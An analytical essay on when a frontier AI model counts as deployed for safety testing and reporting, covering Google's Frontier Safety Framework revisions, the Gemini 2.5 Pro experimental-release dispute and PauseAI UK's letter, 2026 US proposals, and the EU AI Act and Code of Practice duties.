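In version 1.0 of its framework, Google aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. *Effective compute* combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The schedule was the same whether or not a release was labelled experimental or preview. A model could come out between two rounds of testing, in which case Google would rely on a safety margin from the previous round. Google used similar reasoning in 2025, when it relied on tests of Gemini 2.0 for reassurance about Gemini 2.5.

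Version 1.0 also set out levels of safeguards for dangerous models. At one of the higher levels, Google would deploy a model only after showing that the safeguards met a target based on a safety case. The framework did not define deployment, but it included the phrase "large-scale internal deployments", so the word was not limited to finished products.

Version 2.0 of the framework was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it as a more rigorous process for models that reach a critical level. The framework requires a "pre-deployment review", in which the safety case must be approved before "general availability deployment" (Google DeepMind, 2025). If "general availability" means the same there as in Google's launch stages, Google could open a dangerous model to the public as an experimental release or a paid preview before anyone had approved the safety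 case. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's schedule, the public could have used such a model for 84 days before approval was required.

Google did not need this gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it concluded that the model had not reached a critical level and so required no safety case. Version 2.0 also allowed Google to put deployment on hold if its safeguards were not ready. Still, the wording partly supports Google's position in April 2025. Seven weeks before the experimental release, Google had written a policy that tied the formal review before deployment to general availability.

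Google changed the wording in September 2025. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires approval of a safety case before "external deployments". Google DeepMind (2025) described the new rule as a review before "external launches". The change came less than a month after the British lawmakers' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the framework doesn't connect the two, and its version history gives only a date for 3.0.

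Version 3.0 doesn't define external deployment, but the term is hard to read as excluding a public preview. Google contrasts external deployment with internal deployment and with "further development". It also treats the size of a deployment as a factor in its risk, and gives small private deployments as an example of lower risk. This would make little sense if deployment began only at general availability. The framework is slightly less strict about the timing of the tests than about the timing of the safety case. Google promised a risk assessment "for" the first external deployment, and changed the wording to "prior to" in the next version.

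That next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has a glossary that defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", from small private releases to general releases to the public. A free experimental release and a paid preview are therefore both external deployments, regardless of label or price. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* picks out two other changes as the main ones: a new set of lower capability levels that Google tracks and tighter security against model theft, but the glossary matters more for deciding when a model is deployed.

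Google may skip the full assessment only for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, and only if the responsible body inside Google finds the remaining risk acceptable. The glossary limits this category to small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. That excludes experimental models that anyone can sign up to use and previews open to any paying customer.

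General availability no longer has any role in the framework. Once Google has assessed a model for its first external deployment, it repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. A preview that becomes generally available without changes needs no new tests.

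Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. The March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably count as one model under that rule, so developers who noticed clear differences between them could not assume that Google would repeat every safety test. Google decides whether an updated preview gets a full assessment.

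The bigger gap for previews is that none of the framework's four versions contains a promise to publish a model's test results before or at release. In versions 2.0 to 3.1, Google aims to share information with "appropriate government authorities" in a narrow case, when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google could follow version 3.1 exactly and test a model before opening a preview without publishing anything. The same-day model cards it has published since November 2025 go beyond what the framework requires.

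Outside access is also optional under version 3.1, which says Google "may engage" outsiders, including governments, where it thinks this appropriate. Google also approves safety cases internally, so outsiders cannot directly check that the review happened before the first external user got the model.

### American arrangements in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to influence when companies could release their most powerful models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules or procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly after negotiations and testing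 with the Commerce Department.

OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but it came just after the government had shown what it could do to a rival. Axios mentions no written definition of release. In practice, the important step seems to have been opening the model to the public, since OpenAI could already supply it to selected partners. By that standard, both a free experimental release and a preview open to any paying customer would need testing first, though this is an inference from one case.

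Marcus, a longtime advocate of testing AI models before release, said in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that the government's new practice did this only "to some degree". He thought the practice was not mandatory and lacked transparency, independence and breadth.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street brokers under government supervision. Developers of frontier models would at first voluntarily submit them for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would test them for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and deception. Once its methods had proved reliable, a model would have to pass its tests "to be deployed in the US market".

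In the passage that Marcus quotes, Hassabis uses "release" for the voluntary stage and "deployed" for the compulsory one, but defines neither. If "release" includes experimental releases, a 30-day review of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have started on 23 February 2025. If it means only general availability, the review would have started on 18 May, almost eight weeks after the public got access to the model, and Gemini 3 Pro, which never left preview, would not have been reviewed at all.

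"Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum. Under that wording, a developer could submit a model a few days before release and still comply, though the body might refuse to work that fast. The proposal is mainly a promise of outside access, combined with testing by the new body. Neither Axios nor Marcus mentions any duty to publish the results.

Other proposals from that summer suggest different triggers for testing. Axios's *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares Hassabis's plan with those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a federal agency that can block releases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants a US-led international body. By Axios's account, all three want outsiders to examine frontier models before they reach the public. That wording would cover an experimental release more clearly than "deployed" does. Marcus has long argued for testing models "deployed at large scale", which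 would make the requirement depend partly on the number of users. Gemini 2.5 Pro would easily qualify once Google had opened it to free users of its app, but a paid preview with few customers might not.

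## The argument that an experimental release is not yet deployment, and the replies

On 3 April 2025, nine days after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a safety report because the release was "experimental". As TIME recounts the interview, she said that Google had already run safety tests. She said the aim of an experimental rollout was to release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve the model before its production launch. Google would publish a model card with the results of those tests at that launch.

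Doshi was describing when Google publishes model cards. In the remarks TIME reports, she did not interpret any pledge, and Google did not interpret one in its later statements either. In mid-April a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting processes.

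Google does not appear to have claimed publicly that "deploying" in the Seoul commitments excludes experimental releases. The inference that it holds this view comes from Doshi's explanation. The inference is fair, since Google said both that an experimental model did not yet need a report and that it had kept its promises, and a narrow meaning of "deploying" would reconcile the two statements. But Google could also reconcile them by pointing out that the Seoul text sets no deadline for publication, whatever "deploying" means.

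One phrase in the August statement suggests the narrow meaning. Google told TIME that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, check its models "as part of our development process". By Google's account, the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Google therefore seems to have considered the model still in development at that point, though one phrase in a press statement is weak evidence for this.

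There are three separate arguments in Google's defence, and people on both sides have often confused them with one another. The first is that an experimental release is only a trial. The second is that Google tested the model in time and was late only with the paperwork. The third is that the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publication.

### The argument from a limited trial

Doshi's explanation amounts to this:

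1. Google owes the public a model card when it launches a model for production.
2. An experimental release is a limited trial that comes before the production launch and serves to collect feedback.
3. On 25 March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experimental release.
4. Therefore Google did not yet owe the public a model card.

The argument concerns only Google's own practice. It applies to the pledges only if "public releases" in the White House text or "deploying" in the Seoul text means a production launch. The White House wording makes that reading hard to defend. The reading is easier to defend for the Seoul text but helps Google less there, because the commitment that uses "deploying" is to assess risks, and Google says it had already tested the model before 25 March. The narrow reading would help only with work that Google or others did after that date, such as the British institute's tests.

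Premise 1 does not describe what Google went on to do. According to its release notes, Google opened the paid preview the day after Doshi's interview. By her rule, the model card was twelve days late if "production launch" meant that preview, or two months early if it meant general availability. Google may have changed its mind under criticism, which would be to its credit, but in that case the rule did little to constrain when it published the card.

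Premise 1 also has a gap for models that never reach production, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro. A company that publishes safety information only at production launch can let the public use such a model for months and never publish any.

Premise 2 has some support in what Google wrote before the dispute. About two weeks before the release, Google told developers that what it learned from experimental launches "informs how we release models more widely", so the idea of a trial followed by a wider release did not originate with Doshi. But in the same guidance, Google said that experimental models were "available for all users", a phrase it had also used in November 2024. It said the purposes of these releases were to gather feedback, to get updates to developers quickly and to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The last purpose is publicity, which doesn't require a trial.

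The word "limited" fits the rollout less well, because Google opened the model to all users of the Gemini app on 29 March, five days before Doshi spoke. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* (2025) quotes Google's announcement that the model was "taking off" and that its chips were "running hot". That sounds more like a popular launch than a trial. Google did cap how much free users could do, and subscribers paying $20 a month got higher limits and could give the model much longer documents. "Limited" may therefore be accurate about how much each person could use the model, but not about how many people could use it, which matters most if the worry is that one of them might be looking for help with a weapon.

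PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter that the campaign group published on 29 August with the support of dozens of British politicians, instead defines deployment by public access. The signatories write that a frontier AI system has been "deployed in every meaningful sense" when anyone on the internet can use it, and that the experimental label does not release Google from its obligations. On this view, a model's price, support and stability do not affect whether it counts as deployed.

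This definition fits ordinary usage well, and outsiders can check whether a model meets it, which they cannot do with Google's stages. But it has hard cases too. According to Google's launch post of 25 March, *Gemini 2.5*, the model already topped the leaderboard of the comparison site LMArena, so members of the public must have been using it in some form before the release. They could not choose it and perhaps did not know what it was, so it is unclear whether "anyone" could use it in the sense the signatories meant. The free app and the paid preview clearly were open to anyone in that sense.

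Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, objected to the idea of a public trial. In TIME, he compared it to a car manufacturer releasing a vehicle and inviting feedback from the public when they crash, hit pedestrians or find that the brakes don't work. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute had told Nolan and Kahn in April that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards, but that developers of generative AI tended to release first and fix problems later.

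The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model. A closer parallel would be a manufacturer that sells a car it has tested privately and promises to publish the crash results once the final model is out, which is still hardly reassuring. The pedestrians in Croft's version matter because they never agreed to the risk. Users who pick an experimental model have accepted that it may be unreliable, but warning them doesn't settle what the developer owes to people who never use it, such as someone whose network an attacker breaks into with its help.

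Premise 3 is true, but only because Google chose the label. A developer can call its best model experimental for as long as it likes, so if the label postpones a duty, the developer decides when the duty begins. OpenAI did something similar in the same month with a different label. Kahn and Nolan report that it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. At the same time, OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks.

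OpenAI's label is easier to dispute than Google's, because anyone can compare benchmark scores and argue about whether a model is at the frontier. Google's label, "experimental", mostly describes what the developer intends to do next, which outsiders cannot test.

### The argument that only publication was late

Google's other defence doesn't depend on the label at all:

1. A promise to test a model before deployment is about the date of the tests. Publishing the results is a separate matter.
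2. Google finished the necessary tests before 25 March.
3. Therefore Google kept its promise to test, even if the experimental release was a deployment.

This argument is better than the one from a limited trial. If both premises hold, Google kept its testing commitment even if PauseAI UK is right about what "deployment" means.

Premise 1 is right about the Seoul text, where assessing risks and reporting publicly are separate commitments, so a late report does not by itself mean that the testing was late. PauseAI seems to accept this distinction. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, its briefing accompanying the letter, the group says that Google violated only the "spirit" of the testing commitment, by publishing its first report weeks after the release and omitting outside testing from it.

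A late report may be evidence of late testing, however. A report published on release day can only describe tests the developer has already run, but one published three weeks later may include tests run after the release, and readers can't tell when they were run. Kevin Bankston inferred from the thin first model card that Google may not have finished testing before release. His alternative explanation, that Google was holding back finished results until every user had the model, does not fit the facts very well, since the app's free users had already had it for more than two weeks when the card came out.

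The public has only Google's word for premise 2. The newsletter Transformer made this complaint in *Google breaks its promises*, within days of the release. It argued that without a model card, outsiders could not know whether Google had done any safety evaluations or how much risk society was taking on. It noted that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety". Transformer reasoned that where companies regulate themselves, publication is the only means anyone has of enforcing good practice, so outsiders can't distinguish a company that tests without publishing from one that doesn't test.

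Google DeepMind had not answered Transformer's request for comment when the newsletter went to press. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool without a report, but it gave the newsletter some information about its tests on request. Google said the following week that it had tested the model, but its statement left unclear when the dangerous-capability tests took place.

A model card contains specific claims, such as how many challenges a model solved on a named benchmark, which other people can compare with their own results. They cannot do this with a statement that testing took place. A card would not have removed the doubt completely, since the company writes it. Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner who signed the letter, thought it important to know who had tested the model and to have faith in the process.

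The critics also object that the British institute, an outside tester, had no access before the release. Whether that counts against premise 2 depends on which tests were "necessary". The Seoul commitments give companies discretion over outside evaluations, so Google could reply that it judged its own tests sufficient.

That reply would be consistent with the text, but not easily with Google's earlier practice. Politico reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only company to have given the institute a model before deployment. In a report dated 22 April under the G7 code of conduct, Google (2025) said that outside experts and "a government body" had tested Gemini 1.5 with methods they designed themselves. Google wrote that some outside groups worked full-time and others a day or two a week. Such testing needs lead time, and a company that releases models every few months has to plan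 for it. Google has not explained why the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro later than the public.

PauseAI overstated the case against Google. *The Google DeepMind Protest*, its page for a protest it held in June 2025, says that safety experts who looked for the promised report in March found "no external evaluation". They found no published evaluation, which doesn't show that none was done. Google later named three private groups that had worked on the model, and it could easily have prevented the misunderstanding by naming them in April.

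### The argument that Seoul set no date

The last defence is the most legalistic:

1. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations, but no date goes with the promise.
2. A delay of a few weeks does not break a promise that has no date.
3. Google published a model card after 22 days and a fuller one after 34.
4. Therefore Google kept its promise to report.

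Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows the safety practices of AI companies, made this argument when the open letter came out. He also said that the White House promise to publish reports sets no date either. He thought Google might have broken the commitment to assess risks before deploying, depending on how one reads it, but he disliked the letter's emphasis. He thought public release was a poor time to ask for information, because most of the risk comes from a developer's own use of a model. He also thought several other companies were much worse than Google at publishing test results.

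Premise 1 is correct, as the text announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments shows. People disagreed with him about Premise 2. Someone who hears a company promise to report on its models will assume that the report will come in time to be useful, which naturally means when people start using the model. If Google wanted a month or two to report, it could have said so when it signed. A company that makes a reassuring promise is not very convincing when it later defends itself with the narrowest reading of the words.

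The Seoul text set a date for the companies' safety frameworks but no deadline for reports on individual models. Its drafters hedged it carefully, and they could have included such a deadline if all the companies had been willing to accept one. The complaint that Google broke a deadline is therefore weak. Critics have a much stronger case that Google disappointed a reasonable expectation, though a company can do that without breaking any commitment.

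PauseAI puts more weight on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks, and calls Google's silence about government testers an explicit violation. Nolan and Kahn, who had asked Google about those testers, wrote only that Google was "potentially" in violation.

Their caution seems right. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, and it doesn't clearly require an explanation for each model. Google could say that it had described its use of outside testers in the G7 report, thirteen days after Nolan and Kahn's article, when it wrote that independent groups evaluate its frontier models "where appropriate" and report their results to the responsible teams. But readers couldn't tell from this general description whether the British or American institute had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google knew the answer, and gave it for the British institute in August, to a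 magazine, after politicians had complained.

A defender of the letter pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's briefing and to Google's admission about the British institute, and argued that the institute lost much of its purpose if it couldn't examine a model before the public got it. Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without having read everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He also wondered whether he didn't care much about these commitments.

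He conceded less than it might seem. The information about outside testing changed his mind, but nothing in the exchange disproved his point that the reporting promise has no date. He may even have conceded too much, since outside evaluations are required only "as appropriate". Still, his concession shows that Google is more open to criticism over who had the model, and when, than over how long it took to publish the first model card.

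The comparison with other companies is accurate up to a point, since Google had at least published something. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also worried about other apparent violations but had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. That is an ordinary reason for British campaigners to choose a company, and other companies' worse records do not excuse Google's.

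### The best case for waiting

Doshi's explanation was brief, and Google could have said more for it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was changing while people used it, and the March version was current for only six weeks. A full report takes weeks of work, so one on the March version would have described a model that was about to be replaced. A reader who found that report in July could also have mistaken the March results for facts about the stable model, and so felt too safe or too worried.

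Early users also find faults that testers miss. Google wrote in the G7 report that it asks users for feedback on safety as well as quality, and that it uses incidents in its search for risks. On this view, a period of public use is part of testing, and a report written before that period ends leaves out some of the best evidence.

In the same document, Google called "a gradual approach to deployment" a critical way of reducing risk. It tests internally, then releases to trusted testers, then to "a small portion of our user base". It also adds countries and languages in phases and, before each expansion, checks that its safeguards work. Google released Gemini 2.0's newer functions, which combined text with other media, in such phases. If a rule treats the smallest outside trial like a worldwide launch, developers have less reason to run the trial, and the public could end up less safe.

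Requiring every report to come out on release day also has drawbacks. Employees may rush the tests, or spend their last week before a launch writing the report instead of investigating a strange result.

These are good reasons, and any critics who think the label was only ever an excuse are wrong. But the reasons support a different course from the one Google took in March 2025.

The case for gradual deployment depends on the early stages being small. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had only four days to learn from a smaller group of users before the large one got access. Four weeks after the release, Google also described its process as a gradual approach to *deployment*, in which a model reaches outsiders long before it reaches everyone. In that passage at least, a partial release is already a step within deployment. Google was describing its general approach and probably did not mean to define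 the term, but the passage is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model open to the whole public is not yet deployed.

Users will report wrong answers, pointless refusals and offensive remarks, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon will not report it. Google also monitors how people use its products, which may catch some of these users, but only after the misuse has begun. For the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address, the developer therefore has to do most of its testing before the public can use the model.

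A report on a version that will soon be replaced can mislead, but Google can label the report with the version and date, as it did in the revised card of May. People using the March version also needed information about it. Jack Darcy's trouble with his app for trauma survivors after the May update suggests that users need more information when a model is changing quickly.

The remaining problem, rushed work, is a reason for a short, fixed delay. Google could have promised a first report on release day and a full one within a month, or just the full one. Instead it promised a model card at production launch, and in March 2025 nobody outside Google could know when that would be. Google later released a card for the Gemini 3 Pro preview on the same day as the model, which showed that it could publish one before production launch.

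### The open letter's demands

TIME, which had the letter before publication, counted 60 UK parliamentarians among the signatories. PauseAI UK's page lists 63, perhaps because a few people signed late. Of those, 36 sit at Westminster (14 MPs, 20 peers and 2 bishops) and 27 in the devolved legislatures (ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and seven in Wales). They come from more than ten parties and include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, who warned of "a dangerous race" to deploy powerful AI if leading companies treat such commitments as optional.

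The signatories made three demands of Demis Hassabis:

- Google DeepMind should define "deployment" in line with common understanding, so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed.
- It should publish a specific timeline for the release of safety reports on all future models.
- It should state for each release which government agencies and independent groups take part in testing, and exactly when they do so.

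PauseAI had made the same demands at its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. The group ultimately wants a halt to frontier AI development until developers can show that advanced systems will be safe, but these demands are modest, and someone who rejects the halt could accept all of them. A promise to publish within a month of each release would have met the second demand.

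Google seems to have replied only through its statements to TIME and Nolan. It disclosed a little about outside testing but accepted none of the demands. TIME's account includes no answer from Google to the signatories' claim about what deployment means.

Google has since met some of the demands more fully than others. Its April 2026 definition of external deployment is broader than the one the signatories asked for. Its practice of publishing model cards on release day also goes beyond what they asked for, but Google has not promised to continue it. It has done least about outside testers, whom it still does not routinely name.

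Several critics concluded that voluntary promises were the wrong approach. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if companies kept falling short of their own commitments, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk". Miller told TIME that pledges should now be replaced with "real regulation". Such regulation looked unlikely to come soon in Britain. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025, when he was the minister responsible for technology, the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

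## When a model is placed on the market under European Union law

The European Union already has the kind of binding rules that Bankston and Miller wanted. The AI Act, an EU regulation of June 2024, applies to a general-purpose AI model once its developer places it on the market, and giving the public free access normally counts as doing so. If the rules had applied in March 2025, the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly have triggered them. But the main safety report goes to a regulator, so a developer can comply fully and still publish little on release day.

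### The legal definitions

The Act's trigger for general-purpose models is *placing on the market*, not "deployment" or "release". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. *Making available* means supplying the model for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not users pay. The law firm Freshfields reads the two definitions together in the same way.

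These definitions don't mention stability, technical support or suitability for production use, which are the main differences between Google's release stages. The Act doesn't define "commercial activity", so a developer could still argue that a free trial isn't one. That argument would be hard for Google to make, because it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers of its app before free users.

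The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also takes a broad view of what companies gain from free services. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) class a free service that carries paid advertisements as monetisation, and treat access in exchange for personal data in much the same way. The passage concerns a different rule, on open-source models, but it suggests that the Commission would be unlikely to accept the argument that a free chatbot is not commercial.

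A developer has a better argument in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An experimental release looks a little like prototyping, since the developer is gathering feedback on an unfinished product. But the exclusion ends when the developer places the model on the market, and a free public trial does that if it counts as a commercial supply, whatever the developer calls the trial.

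Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, seems to narrow the exclusion further. As quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), a legal commentary, the recital limits the exclusion to models used before they are placed on the market "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Google would struggle to meet the "sole purpose" condition, because it had told developers that its experimental releases also served to highlight its pace of innovation.

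This is still open to argument, because "sole" appears only in the recital, which helps courts interpret the Act but is not binding by itself. The Act also does not define when a group of testers becomes a market. A developer has a good claim to be prototyping if it gives an unfinished model to twenty researchers under contract, but not if it gives the model to everyone with an account. A long waiting list or a trial with invited customers is harder to classify.

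### What the Commission's guidelines add

The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 to explain how it will apply the Act. In its examples, a developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU through an API, a cloud service, a software library or a public download site, or as a physical copy. Copying the model onto a customer's machines, building it into a chatbot website or mobile app, and some internal uses also count. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to developers and in Google's chatbot app from the first day, so it would have matched at least two of these examples if people in the EU could use it.

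Neither the guidelines nor the European Commission's *General FAQ* about them mentions beta, experimental or preview releases. Most of the guidelines' examples depend on when a model is available "for the first time", and none depends on how finished it is. A developer could still think the question is open because these releases are not mentioned, but an exception for public trials would need some other basis in the law. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

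The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large *pre-training run*, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. It counts anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as producing another version of the same model.

On this reading, Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market only once, in March 2025. The paid preview, the May update and the stable release were all versions of a model already on the market. General availability therefore has no legal effect of its own for a model the public could already use. Google's framework now similarly groups versions by the original training run.

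If the four Flash models that Google released between May and September 2026 all came from one pre-training run, the Commission may regard the later ones as updates to a model already on the market. Google would still have to keep its documentation current and assess risks throughout the model's life, but whether each launch needed a new full assessment would depend on how much the model had changed.

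### What is due before a model reaches the market

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Any model that matches the most advanced ones also qualifies, so Google's Pro models very probably do.

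The first duty, to notify the European Commission, can arise long before release. A developer must do so within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan their computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the large pre-training run and to give notice then if the estimate is above the threshold.

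The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the details of testing and reporting. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out what signatories must do before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

A signatory first needs a safety framework, which it must approve at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and within four weeks of notifying the Commission. It must then finish a full risk assessment. This covers at least four dangers:

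- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, allowing for a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

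The company reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, in a *Model Report*. This contains much more than a typical model card. The company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also provide the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each.

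The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. A signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it accepted the risks and how it decided to proceed. The extra time applies only to the report, so the company must still finish the assessment before it places the model on the market.

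This is close to Google's defence that only the paperwork for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Under the Code, that defence could succeed only for a limited time, and only if the company had given the regulator its reasons in the meantime. Fifteen business days from 25 March 2025 would have ended on 15 April, a day before the first model card and almost two weeks before the one with dangerous-capability results.

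### Outside evaluators, updates and staged access

The Code is stricter than the Seoul commitments about outside testing. Evaluators who do not depend on the developer financially or managerially must take part in the full assessment, and they should have enough time to do it. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests, which for a launch on 25 March would mean access from late February. The UK AI Security Institute's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro came too late to meet this requirement, but the private groups that Google named might have met it if they had the model earlier.

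A company may go without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risks. The Commission also plans to take into account that the market for such evaluators is still young.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception allows the kind of argument Google made about Gemini 3 Flash, that it was weaker than Gemini 3 Pro. A model that clearly outperforms everything the company has assessed would not qualify.

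Under the exception, a company may also use an older model for comparison even if it never went through the full assessment, provided it was on the market before July 2025, when the experts published the chapter. The company must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore serve as a reference for weaker models.

For updates, the main issue is whether the change undermines the company's reasons for calling the risks acceptable, as a material increase in capability can. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the new version, although it may again get extra time to send the report. A small change to a preview would not require this. The company makes this judgement first, so deciding when an updated preview needs new tests remains difficult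 under the Code.

The Code also encourages gradual releases. Its examples of safeguards include limiting API access to vetted users and expanding access step by step "based on post-market monitoring". The Code defines post-market monitoring as monitoring that starts when a company places the model on the market, so a company that uses it to decide when to expand access must already have done so. Under the Code, a staged release is therefore a safe way to enter the market, but it does not postpone the duties that come with entering it.

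### What the regulator receives and what the public can read

The Act and the Code require several documents, which go to different readers. For a model with systemic risk the main ones are:

| Document | Who receives it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model has or will have systemic risk | The Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will |
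| Safety framework | The AI Office | Within five business days of its approval |
| Model Report | The AI Office | By placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later on the conditions above |
| Summary of the framework and Model Report | The public, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | No date |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office on request, with a separate set for companies that build on the model | Ready when the model is placed on the market |
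| Summary of the training content | The public | Required for every model on the market |

Of these documents, the AI Act requires the developer to publish only the summary of training content, which is mainly useful to copyright holders and doesn't cover whether a model could help someone attack a network. The Code requires signatories to publish the safety summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. They don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

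The Code therefore gives the public no more certainty about dates than the Seoul commitments do. A signatory could send its Model Report to the Commission on release day and publish a summary weeks later without missing any deadline. The Commission must protect trade secrets and public security when it handles the report, so the public might not learn what it contains.

This is still a large improvement on relying on a developer's word, because a regulator with the full results can ask questions and demand changes. Under the Code, signatories must also give independent evaluators free access after release, in some cases to a version with the fewest safety restrictions. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But a user who wants to know on the first day whether a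 preview is dangerous still depends on the developer choosing to publish.

Companies that build on a preview are better placed, because the Act requires the model's developer to give them information about its capabilities and limitations. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* also requires signatories to have documented the model by the time they place it on the market. Jack Darcy, whose app relied on a preview, would be entitled to the information required by the Act if the EU rules applied to him.

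### Google's signature and the Commission's powers

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code. Signatories can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign have to justify their own methods and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing does not change what triggers Google's obligations, because where the Act defines a term, that definition prevails over any other reading of the Code.

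The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply. Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through all three of its public stages before August 2025, so the 2027 deadline applies to it whichever stage counts as placing it on the market.

The transition rule gives developers an unusual reason to want an early trial to count as placing on the market, because the European Commission applies the extension to the model's whole life. A company that opened an experimental model to Europeans in July 2025 could claim the extra two years for a stable version released that autumn. That company would then find it difficult to argue that its later experimental releases were not on the market.

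Gemini 3 Pro came too late to qualify for the extension. The rules applied to it from the day the preview opened, 18 November 2025, even though it never became generally available. But the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, almost five months after Google withdrew the model. During the rules' first year, the AI Office also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put the whole Code into practice.

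The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and have a model recalled from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That fits the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins with pre-training, but a developer might object that a model has no "provider" until it reaches the market.

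These powers are large for the number of people who will use them. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes how the AI Office had planned to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use formal powers where discussions were not enough.

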